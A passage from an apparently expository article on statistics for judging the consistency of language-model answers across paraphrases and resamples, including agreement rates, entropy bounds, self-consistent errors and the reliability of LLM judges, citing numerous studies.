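For the South Pole question, *a* is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. Two wordings would therefore get different answers slightly more than half the time, even though one answer has a clear majority. Ecologists use the same formula for the probability that two animals drawn at random belong to the same species. Faghih and colleagues report its complement, 1 − *a*, as a mismatch rate.

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the answer to the next wording:

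*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Entropy is zero if every wording gets the same answer and rises as the answers become more numerous and more evenly spread. It is ln 3, or 1.10, for three equally common answers and 0.90 for a 60/30/10 split. Farquhar and colleagues group replies by meaning and call the entropy across those groups "semantic entropy". Their simplest version uses only the number of replies in each group.

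| Answer shares (%) | Modal share | Agreement rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90, 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 60, 40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.23 |

In practice the checker has only a sample. Suppose ten wordings produce six replies of "Amundsen", three of "Scott" and one of "Shackleton". Squaring the observed shares gives 0.46 again, but this counts each wording as agreeing with itself, so it is better to count only pairs of different wordings. Of the 45 such pairs, 15 agree on "Amundsen" and 3 on "Scott", so the estimated agreement rate is 18/45, or 0.40.

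Some researchers instead report the share of questions on which all paraphrases get the same answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of about 70% to 85% on average across models and benchmarks, with two, three or four different answers to the remaining questions. This share depends on the number of paraphrases, because each one adds another chance of disagreement. If a model's answers to a question split 90/10, three wordings will be unanimous 73% of the time and ten wordings only 35% of the time, but the agreement rate is 0.82 in both cases.

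The modal share, the agreement rate and the entropy depend only on the sizes of the groups, not on which answers are correct. All three would be the same if the model replied "Scott" to 60% of the wordings and "Amundsen" to 30%, instead of the reverse. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) put questions from Japan's licensing exam for dietitians to several chatbots ten times each, in independent sessions, and calculated the entropy of the answers. ChatGPT's answers varied relatively little even though it got relatively few of the questions right.

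### An upper limit on the probability of the correct answer

The agreement rate does set an upper limit on how often the model can be right. The correct answer is either one of the answers in the sum Σ *p*ₖ² or an answer that the model never gives, in which case its probability is zero. Since squares cannot be negative, no single term can exceed the whole sum:

*p*(correct)² ≤ *a*, and therefore *p*(correct) ≤ √*a*

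For the 60/30/10 split, √*a* is √0.46, or 0.68, so the agreement rate alone shows only that at most 68% of wordings get the correct answer. The actual share could be 60%, 30% or 10%, depending on which answer is correct, or zero if none of the three is.

In classical test theory, a test's correlation with its construct cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Similarly, a model's probability of answering correctly, *p*(correct), cannot exceed the square root of the probability that its answers to two wordings agree. This is because the model answers both wordings correctly with probability *p*(correct)², and its answers agree whenever both are correct.

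The agreement rate sets no useful lower limit on the probability of the correct answer. If the model wrongly replies "Scott" to every wording, the agreement rate is 1, the upper limit is 1 and the probability of the correct answer is 0. Knowing how many answers are possible helps very little. With only yes and no as possible answers, an agreement rate of 0.82 implies a 90/10 split, so the correct answer has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. As agreement rises to 1, these two probabilities move to 1 and 0, where the model is either right for every wording or wrong for every wording.

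A checker who knows the whole distribution of answers can use the modal share instead of the square root of the agreement rate, because it sets a tighter limit on accuracy (0.60 instead of 0.68 in the example). The agreement rate is more useful when there are many questions and only two wordings of each. The modal share of two answers means little, but the share of questions on which both wordings get the same answer estimates the average agreement rate. The square root of that average limits the model's average accuracy, because the average of several square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. If the two wordings agree on 81% of a large set of questions, the model's average accuracy cannot be much above 90%.

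The limit holds for the underlying probabilities, but a limit estimated from a small sample can be too low. With the 60/30/10 split, three wordings have an 11% chance of getting three different answers. Counting pairs would then give an estimated agreement rate of 0, which seems to imply that the model is never right, even though it is right 60% of the time if "Amundsen" is correct. Summing the squares of the observed shares instead gives an estimated agreement rate of 1/3 and a limit of 0.58, which is still too low.

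### What a finite number of paraphrases can establish

Suppose that ten paraphrases all get the same answer. Let *q* be the share of all suitable wordings that would get a different one. The chance that ten independently drawn wordings include none of these is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. If *q* is 26%, this chance is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. If *q* were any larger, ten unanimous answers would be a coincidence of less than one in twenty, so 26% is the upper limit on *q* at 95% confidence. For *n* unanimous answers, the limit is:

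1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless. The same caution applies to concluding from a handful of paraphrases that an answer is stable.

If three paraphrases all get the same answer, up to 63% of wordings could still get a different one, at 95% confidence. With thirty unanimous answers, that limit falls to about 10%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 unanimous answers, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. For a large number of paraphrases *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, so halving it takes about twice as many paraphrases.

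The calculation assumes that the wordings are independent draws from the population of interest, but ten paraphrases from one model may closely resemble one another. If seven of them are so similar to the other three that they are very unlikely to get different answers, the sample provides little more information than three wordings would, and the limit is closer to 63% than to 26%. The result also applies only to the kind of wording in the sample. Results from ten polished paraphrases by GPT-4.1-mini are weak evidence of how a model would respond to hurried questions full of spelling mistakes.

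Checking more questions does not solve this problem for any single question. A researcher who tries ten wordings of each of 1,000 questions can estimate the average agreement rate precisely, but anyone relying on one of the answers still has only ten wordings of that question. Even with thousands of wordings, the calculation would put an upper bound only on how often the model gives a different answer, not on the chance that the answer is wrong.

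### Rephrasing as an estimate of the model's confidence

*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) uses the modal share to estimate a model's confidence in an answer. Language models compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, but the companies that sell access to them often don't reveal these probabilities. Users can still rephrase the question and count the answers. If two out of three versions get "Athens" and one gets "Paris", the estimated confidence in "Athens" is 67%.

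Yang and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why this might work. Consider a multiple-choice question on which only two options, A and B, are serious candidates. In its last layer, the model in effect computes a score *s*, which is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. The score determines the model's internal probability of A:

internal probability of A = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

With random sampling switched off, the model picks the more probable option, so it answers A whenever the score *s* is positive. Rephrasing the question shifts the score by a random amount *ε*, and the model then answers A whenever *s* + *ε* is positive, that is, whenever *ε* > −*s*.

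The crucial assumption is that *ε* follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. For this distribution, the probability that *ε* exceeds −*s* is exactly 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The share of rephrasings that get answer A therefore equals the model's internal probability of A. With a score of 1, for instance, the internal probability is 0.73, and 73% of the rephrasings should get answer A.

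The noise must have the right size as well as the right shape. If the rephrasings shifted the score only half as much, 88% of them would get answer A, and if they shifted it twice as much, only 62% would. Very mild rewording therefore overstates a model's confidence, and drastic rewording understates it. Yang and colleagues measured the shifts for one model and one style of rephrasing and found an approximately logistic distribution. They proved the result only for two options, though they expected it to be informative when two options are much more probable than the rest.

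Yang and colleagues tested the method on three small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2, so that they could compare it with the models' internal probabilities. The multiple-choice questions came from three sets, including ARC-Challenge, a collection of difficult school science questions. Each model rephrased a question ten times, leaving the answer options unchanged, and then answered each version. The researchers tried four styles of rephrasing, from replacing words with synonyms to expanding the question with extra context.

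They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the correct answer has the higher score in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and an uninformative score gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all of them would leave the AUROC unchanged.

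For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, the best style of rephrasing had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the internal probabilities. But accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.60, because the majority answer over the rephrasings replaced the answer to the original question. Rephrasing had the higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and question set, and the lower accuracy in eight.

The two results may be connected. If rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one, the ten rephrasings will often disagree, which makes the new error easy to detect. Creating such errors can raise the AUROC without making the model more useful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and recommend also checking the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcome. It penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, so lower is better. For Mistral-7B on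 ARC-Challenge, the score was 0.509 with rephrasing and 0.503 with the internal probabilities. The internal probabilities scored better in seven of the nine combinations.

Yang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because some rephrasings destroyed the meaning of the question, and their examples support this. One original question was about which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The larger Llama model expanded it into a question about which part has "the most significant logic-based influence on the breakdown of food". Screening would have removed such versions. A user could also keep the answer to the original wording and use the rephrasings only to decide how much to trust it.

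Even if every rephrasing were perfect and the noise exactly logistic, the method would recover only the probability that the model assigns to an answer, because the derivation does not depend on which answer is correct. If the correct answer is "Amundsen" but the model's score favours "Scott" by 4, the model's internal probability of "Scott" is 98%, and about 98% of the rephrasings will get that wrong answer.

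Such an estimate is helpful if the model's internal probabilities match its accuracy, for example if it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that the match was good after models' initial training on text but worse after further training on human feedback.

Rewording has since become a common method, and *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as a way to estimate a model's uncertainty. In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) combined it with resampling. They used ChatGPT to write nine paraphrases of each question, ran every version several times, and compared how similar the questions were with how similar the answers were. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, their measure had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79 on five question sets, compared with 0.52 to 0.68 for semantic entropy, which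 uses only one wording. Without the repeated runs, their measure's AUROC was 0.60 to 0.74.

Song and colleagues also offer a geometric argument for rewording. Think of the true answers as heights on an accurate map, and of the model's answers as heights on a second map. The checker has only the second map, but knows that certain points lie on the same contour line of the first, just as paraphrases have the same true answer. If the second map shows different heights for these points, it must be wrong somewhere. For small steps of typical size *σ* along the true contour, the variance of the heights on the second map is approximately:

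variance ≈ *σ*² × (steepness of the second map)² × sin² *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between the directions in which the two maps rise most steeply. The more the directions differ, the more the model's answers vary. But if the second map shows every point 100 metres too high, both maps rise in the same direction everywhere, so the angle and the variance are both zero even though every height on the second map is wrong.

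## How often stable answers are wrong

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 of them right. A checker then rewords every question to find out which answers are stable. If 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones are stable, 760 stable answers are right and 80 are wrong. A stable answer is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for all answers. If 80% of the wrong answers are stable instead of 40%, 160 wrong answers pass the check, and a stable answer is right only 83% of the time.

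| Wrong answers that are stable | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Chance that a stable answer is right | Chance that an unstable answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 760 | 80 | 90% | 25% |
| 80% | 760 | 160 | 83% | 50% |
| 95% | 760 | 190 | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, instability is more informative than stability. A stable answer is 10 percentage points more likely to be right than an average answer, while an unstable one is 55 points less likely.

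Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Finding that an answer is stable multiplies those odds by the ratio of the stability rates for right and wrong answers, 0.95/0.40 or 2.375, which gives 9.5 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If the model gets only 200 of the 1,000 questions right, the same rates produce 190 stable right answers and 320 stable wrong ones, so a stable answer is right about 37% of the time.

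Without an answer key, a checker sees only the total number of stable answers, and the same total can result from very different rates of stability among right and wrong answers. A model that gets only 500 of 1,000 questions right would also give about 840 stable answers if 95% of its right answers and 73% of its wrong ones were stable. About 57% of those stable answers would be right. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure these rates.

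### Small changes in accuracy, large changes in single answers

Faghih and colleagues used factual and mathematical questions in their paraphrase checks of 13 models. The factual questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short questions on which most models score poorly, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The mathematical questions came from GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. GPT-3.5 dates from the winter of 2022–23, and GPT-4o, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024. The newest models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and the Qwen 3 family, came out in April 2025.

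GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% when the researchers used the majority result over all wordings, but the two results differed on 13.9% of the 1,040 questions. Accuracy barely changed because the model lost about 45 right answers and gained about 46. On roughly 50 more questions, it switched between giving a wrong answer and giving none. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model, had an accuracy of 16.9% on TruthfulQA by either count, although the results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

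GPT-4.1 answered every wording correctly for 25.0% of the SimpleQA questions and at least one wording correctly for 49.2%. Its success therefore depended on the wording for about a quarter of the questions, and it was never right for about half. Faghih and colleagues interpret even one right answer as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not always retrieve it, since a lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer could be almost anything. This is less convincing for a question such as the year of an event when only a few years are plausible, because a model that guesses afresh for each of several wordings may well get one right.

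They also report how often all wordings of a question got the same label ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted"). They give one rate for questions the model answered correctly in the original wording and another for the rest. These correspond to the two stability rates in the worked example. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Model and question set | Accuracy on original wording | Same label throughout, if first answer was right | Same label throughout, if it was not | Constant labels that are "correct" |
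|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38% | 66% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SimpleQA | 16% | 56% | 77% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76% | 77% | 46% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 71% | 70% | 52% | 76% |

On TruthfulQA, answers were more likely to be correct when their label stayed constant. On SimpleQA, a constant label made almost no difference for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini's answers were less likely to be correct when the label was constant, because its failures were more consistent than its successes.

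These figures imply that GPT-4.1's answers got the same label in every wording for about 61% of the SimpleQA questions, while the researchers' main results put the share at 70%. GPT-4.1 answered only 25% of the questions correctly in every wording, so for about 36% to 45% of them its answers got the same label every time, but a label other than "correct".

Not all of these are stable wrong answers. GPT-4.1 declined to answer about 12% of the questions in their original wording, and a user can see that a refusal is not an answer. Answers that are both labeled "incorrect" can also differ from each other. On MATH-500, GPT-3.5's answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a question differed in label (correct or incorrect) 13% of the time, but the numbers it gave differed 35% of the time. For GPT-4.1, which made few mistakes there, the figures were 3% and 5%.

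### How well stability separates right answers from wrong ones

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared the answers themselves, by exact match where the format was fixed and by similarity of meaning where it was open. They tested 16 models on six sets of questions and calculated how well stability separated right answers from wrong ones when they reworded the question, resampled the answer, or put a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they said that an artist might release an EP in any year. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

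| Questions | Rewording | Resampling | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

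Paraphrase stability was clearly informative on four of the six sets. It was nearly useless on the statistics questions, where a right answer was more stable than a wrong one in only 55% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues found many statistics questions on which the models were inaccurate but stable. In a larger group of 26 models, the newer ones were generally more stable on the statistics questions.

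Rewording did slightly worse than resampling on every set, even though it varies more. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the meaning of the question. Such a paraphrase can make a correct answer look unstable, as the faulty GSM8K paraphrases apparently did for GPT-4.1.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, so it can be good even when most stable answers are wrong. On SimpleQA, stability under rewording had an AUROC of 0.77, but the score differed from actual accuracy by 41 percentage points on average. A user could reasonably check the least stable answers first, but 90% agreement does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

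### Consistent models and accurate models

Even if stability cannot show that a single answer is right, it might still help to identify good models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* covers 34 models released between 2022 and late 2024, tested on almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions with five paraphrases each. The answer varied on 15% to 30% of questions, usually between only two options. Fewer than 5% of all questions got three different answers, and fewer than 1% got all four.

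Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. A likely reason is that some small models ignored the question. Four of them, including two versions of the 2022 model BLOOM, had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, which would happen if all four always picked the same option number.

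Answers can be stable even when a question has no correct answer. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, such as whether higher education should be free, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". Three of the models were from around the beginning of 2025 (DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and two were older (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B). About 90% of the newer models' answers matched the majority answer for their question.

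Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most stable of the five models but gave the same answer as any other model only 33% to 48% of the time. If two models disagreed this often on factual questions while each gave stable answers, at least one of them would be consistently wrong on many of those questions.

Part of this stability may have come from a general preference for one answer, such as "Yes". Alhetelah and Ahmad corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was about 0.65 for the three newer models but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

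### Errors that survive resampling

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when the wording of a question stays the same. For each question, they collected one answer without random sampling and 15 with it. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning, and inconsistent if the first answer was wrong and the 16 did not all agree.

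They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, all released between July and September 2024. The questions were about science (SciQ) and general knowledge (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

If paraphrase checks follow the same pattern, they become less useful as models improve. The model in the worked example makes 80 stable errors and 120 unstable ones. Suppose a larger model corrects 90 of the unstable errors and none of the stable ones. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 89%, but 73% of its remaining errors are stable. If 95% of its correct answers are still stable, a stable answer is correct about 91% of the time. That is hardly more than before and only two points above the larger model's overall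 accuracy.

Tan and colleagues tested whether existing methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Across four models and both sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

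The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the answers agreed, so a method that relies on disagreement cannot detect them. Such a method can even do worse than chance, because some right answers vary. For instance, if every self-consistent error and 92% of right answers had zero entropy, the ties would count as half and the AUROC would be 0.46. The number of such errors is therefore more informative than the failure to detect them.

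Methods that do not rely on agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors, although the definition of these errors does not guarantee that. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC of the model's internal probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63. Tan and colleagues also trained a small program, called a probe, to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. Its AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.79, so the internal activity contains some information about these errors that is missing from the model's answers. But training the probe required answers already marked as right or wrong.

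The experiment involved no paraphrases, so it does not show how many self-consistent errors would persist after rewording, though some probably would not. Faghih and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4.1 failed to answer correctly in their original wording, and found that it answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 20% of those from SimpleQA and 45% of those from TruthfulQA. But these failures included refusals, and nobody had tested whether the model would repeat them under resampling. Wu and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that rewording catches many more errors overall.

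### Why wrong answers repeat

The simplest explanation for a stable wrong answer is that the model has learned something false, such as that Scott reached the Pole first. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause may be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training on example answers, but they did not test either idea.

Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. If widespread misconceptions were the main cause, the models should have shared more of these errors. Most seem to be peculiar to one model, so comparing models can reveal some of them. This result comes from a single pair of models, though, and Wu and colleagues suspect that shared misconceptions explain the stable errors in statistics. Their evidence is that 16 models did badly on the same questions on average while giving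 stable answers, but this doesn't show that the models gave the same wrong answers.

A model that applies its ideas consistently will also apply its mistaken ones consistently. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a medical case study in which models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. This was true even after the researchers controlled for the models' benchmark scores.

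The format of a question can also make errors repeat. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers agree. With four options, two wrong answers chosen at random agree a third of the time. Models may also favour an option because of its position, and rewording the question will not reveal this if the options stay in the same order. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment by Kaihua Ding in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its resampled answers agreed. This figure is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions.

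Althoubi's own experiment tests the effect of reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models produce before they answer. It uses Qwen 3 because users can switch its reasoning on or off, whereas a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in size and training too. Althoubi put mathematical, scientific and general questions to the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, asking each question eight times in each mode, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question agreed.

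This is the agreement rate calculated for wrong answers only. For example, if five of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those are "12" and one is "15", then 6 of the 10 pairs of wrong answers agree and the rate is 0.60.

The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of questions). For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The rate was also higher in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could make using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. This suggests that the increase did not occur only because reasoning prevents many errors and leaves the more persistent ones.

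Reasoning made errors more repetitive, which is a problem for someone relying on stable answers, but it also made errors much rarer. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. However, agreement separated right from wrong answers slightly less well with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. Differences on individual question sets were too small to be conclusive.

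Althoubi also tested two models from the Gemma 3 family, released in March 2025, and two from Olmo 3, released in November 2025. On MATH-500, wrong answers agreed more often in all four reasoning models than in any of the four without reasoning. These results all came from resampling, but Faghih and colleagues also used paraphrases to compare Qwen 3 with and without reasoning. Averaged over their four question sets, reasoning made the models more accurate and more stable, but the benefit depended on the questions. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 47% to 73%, and the share of questions on which the original result differed from the majority fell from 16% to 8%. On SimpleQA, its accuracy stayed between 2% and 3% and that share rose from 16% to 20%, perhaps because reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

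## Why a reliability coefficient depends on what is being compared

A reliability coefficient measures how large the real differences between test takers are relative to the random errors in their scores. The same test can therefore be highly reliable in one group and unreliable in another, even if its errors are equally large in both.

The arithmetic test had a reliability of 0.84 in the whole year group, where true scores had a variance of 21 and errors a variance of 4. If the school gives the test only to its top set, where true scores have a variance of 4, and the errors stay the same size, reliability falls to 4/8, or 0.50. The standard error of measurement is still 2 marks, so each pupil's mark is as accurate as before. But the pupils in the top set are so alike that errors of this size often put the weaker of two pupils ahead. Psychometricians call this effect range restriction.

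The objects of measurement are the people or things that a researcher wants to tell apart. In tests of AI systems, these may be models, questions or answers. When they are models, range restriction affects the strongest ones most. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a set of questions can have high reliability across all the models tested and still be useless for ranking the best ones, because those models get almost every question right.

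With only one pupil, there are no differences between pupils to compare with the errors. The standard deviation of the scores on each form is zero, so the correlation is zero divided by zero. For the same reason, a reliability coefficient is undefined for one model answering one question, however many paraphrases the checker tries.

### Agreement and error on a single question

The agreement rate, by contrast, is defined for a single question, and it can be high when reliability is low. Suppose a model answers two sets of 100 questions, with each question in two wordings, and a checker marks each reply right or wrong using an answer key. In each set, the model answers six questions correctly in only one wording, three in the first wording and three in the second.

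| Question set | Right in both wordings | Right in only one | Wrong in both | Same mark in both | Correlation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94 | 6 | 0 | 94% | −0.03 |
| Mixed | 47 | 6 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 |

Rewording a question changes whether the model answers it correctly equally often in both sets. But in the easy set, the model never fails a question in both wordings, so a failure in one wording does not help predict a failure in the other. In the mixed set, when the model fails a question in one wording, it almost always fails it in the other too.

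The measure of "brittleness" in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. *Brittlebench* splits the variance in a model's right and wrong answers into stable differences between questions and changes within a question when the prompt changes. The second part accounted for up to half of a model's variance. In the example above, the same calculation gives 52% for the easy set and 6% for the mixed set, so such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the model gets right.

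Romanou and colleagues also tested typos, odd spacing and extra text. Typos and similar changes to words lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did. On six multiple-choice sets, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 percentage points of accuracy under the worst change of that kind and 0.4 points under the worst kind of paraphrase. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively.

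Psychometricians can calculate a conditional standard error of measurement for a single test taker. Lee and Harris define it as the standard deviation of a person's scores over repeated measurements, so it does not require anyone else's scores. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses similar figures for a model's answer to one survey question. The first is the standard deviation over ten runs of the same prompt, and the second is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the prompt, which combine three tones with ten descriptions of a persona. If a model gives fewer than two valid replies, the paper leaves the first figure undefined rather than setting it to zero, so that a refusal does not look like perfect stability. Only a third figure, the spread of different models' average answers to the question, requires more than one model.

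### KR-20 when a model does the marking

Many developers use one language model, called an LLM judge, to mark the output of another. Zhu (2026) showed in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that a reliability coefficient calculated from the judge's marks may reveal little about the judge.

One of the coefficients was KR-20, a measure of internal consistency that Kuder and Richardson published in 1937:

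KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*s*²)

*K* is the number of items, *p*ⱼ is the share of test takers who get item *j* right, and *s*² is the variance of their total scores. The variance of a single item is *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ). If success on one item were unrelated to success on another, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and KR-20 would be zero. If people who get one item right also tend to get the others right, the totals vary more and KR-20 rises towards 1.

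In Zhu's experiment, the test takers were 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, which served as the items, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was in the answer. Zhu had constructed the answers to include some claims and omit others, often replacing an omitted claim with a similar but different sentence, so the correct verdicts were known. In one case, Haiku marked a claim about an expansion valve as present in an answer about refrigerators that never mentioned a valve.

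The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the claims. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same coefficient, so the low value is not a measure of the judge's quality.

The design of the answers explains the value for the correct verdicts. The totals had a variance of about 4.7, and each of the ten items had a variance of about 0.25, so KR-20 was about 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/4.7), or 0.52.

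The judge's value was so close partly by coincidence. Zhu calculated that KR-20 would have averaged 0.47 if the judge had made the same proportion of errors independently of one another. But the errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised the coefficient to 0.52. When a judge is repeatedly too generous to the same answer, the extra marks count in KR-20 as a real difference between that answer and the others.

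Zhu then simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7% and varied only the answers. When every answer was expected to contain half of the claims, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When the expected share ranged from 10% to 90%, KR-20 averaged 0.68. The judge's error rate mattered less at realistic levels. Raising it from 0% to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04 with the widest range of answers. A judge with a 20% error rate had about the same coefficient (0.457) as one with a 10% error rate (0.451) because it marked a more varied set of answers.

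Two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions had a similar problem. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge made the correct decision on 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index was 0.60, but it is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of being correct. The Livingston-Lewis estimate was 0.81, and it treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list to estimate how often the decision would match one based on the whole list. When calculated from the correct verdicts, the two statistics were 0.54 and 0.78, even though all the decisions were right.

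Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge itself requires either verified answers or a study that varies the judge, for example by rewording its instructions.

### The 0.7 threshold for judges

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions given to seven models that judged summaries, dialogue, chatbot responses and images. Each instruction had four versions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms. The researchers regarded a fully rewritten instruction as a new instrument that needed its own test.

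They analysed the ratings with a graded response model, a form of item response theory for ratings on a scale. It estimates the hidden quality of each text or image, and how each version of the instruction turns quality into a rating. Choi and colleagues derived two measures from it. The first, prompt consistency, is based on how much the estimated quality varies among things with the same rating, and how much this variation changes from one version of the instruction to another. The second, marginal reliability, is a ratio:

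marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

They considered a marginal reliability above 0.7 acceptable and wrote that a low value suggests the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Zhu objects that marginal reliability also depends on which texts the judge rates. If quality has a variance of 0.60 and the average uncertainty is 0.20, marginal reliability is 0.75 and the judge passes. In a set of more similar texts, where quality has a variance of 0.30, an equally precise judge would have a marginal reliability of 0.60 and fail.

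Some of Choi and colleagues' results are hard to explain by the judges' ability alone. When the judges rated whether chatbot replies were understandable, all seven had a marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53. It seems more likely that the replies differed little, or that a two-value scale was too coarse, than that none of the judges could recognise an understandable reply. For ratings of how natural a reply sounded, GPT-4o's marginal reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the scale had five points instead of three.

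The wording of the prompts still mattered on the image tasks, even though marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96). The measure of inconsistency between prompts ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, above the limit of 0.10.

### Separating the sources of error

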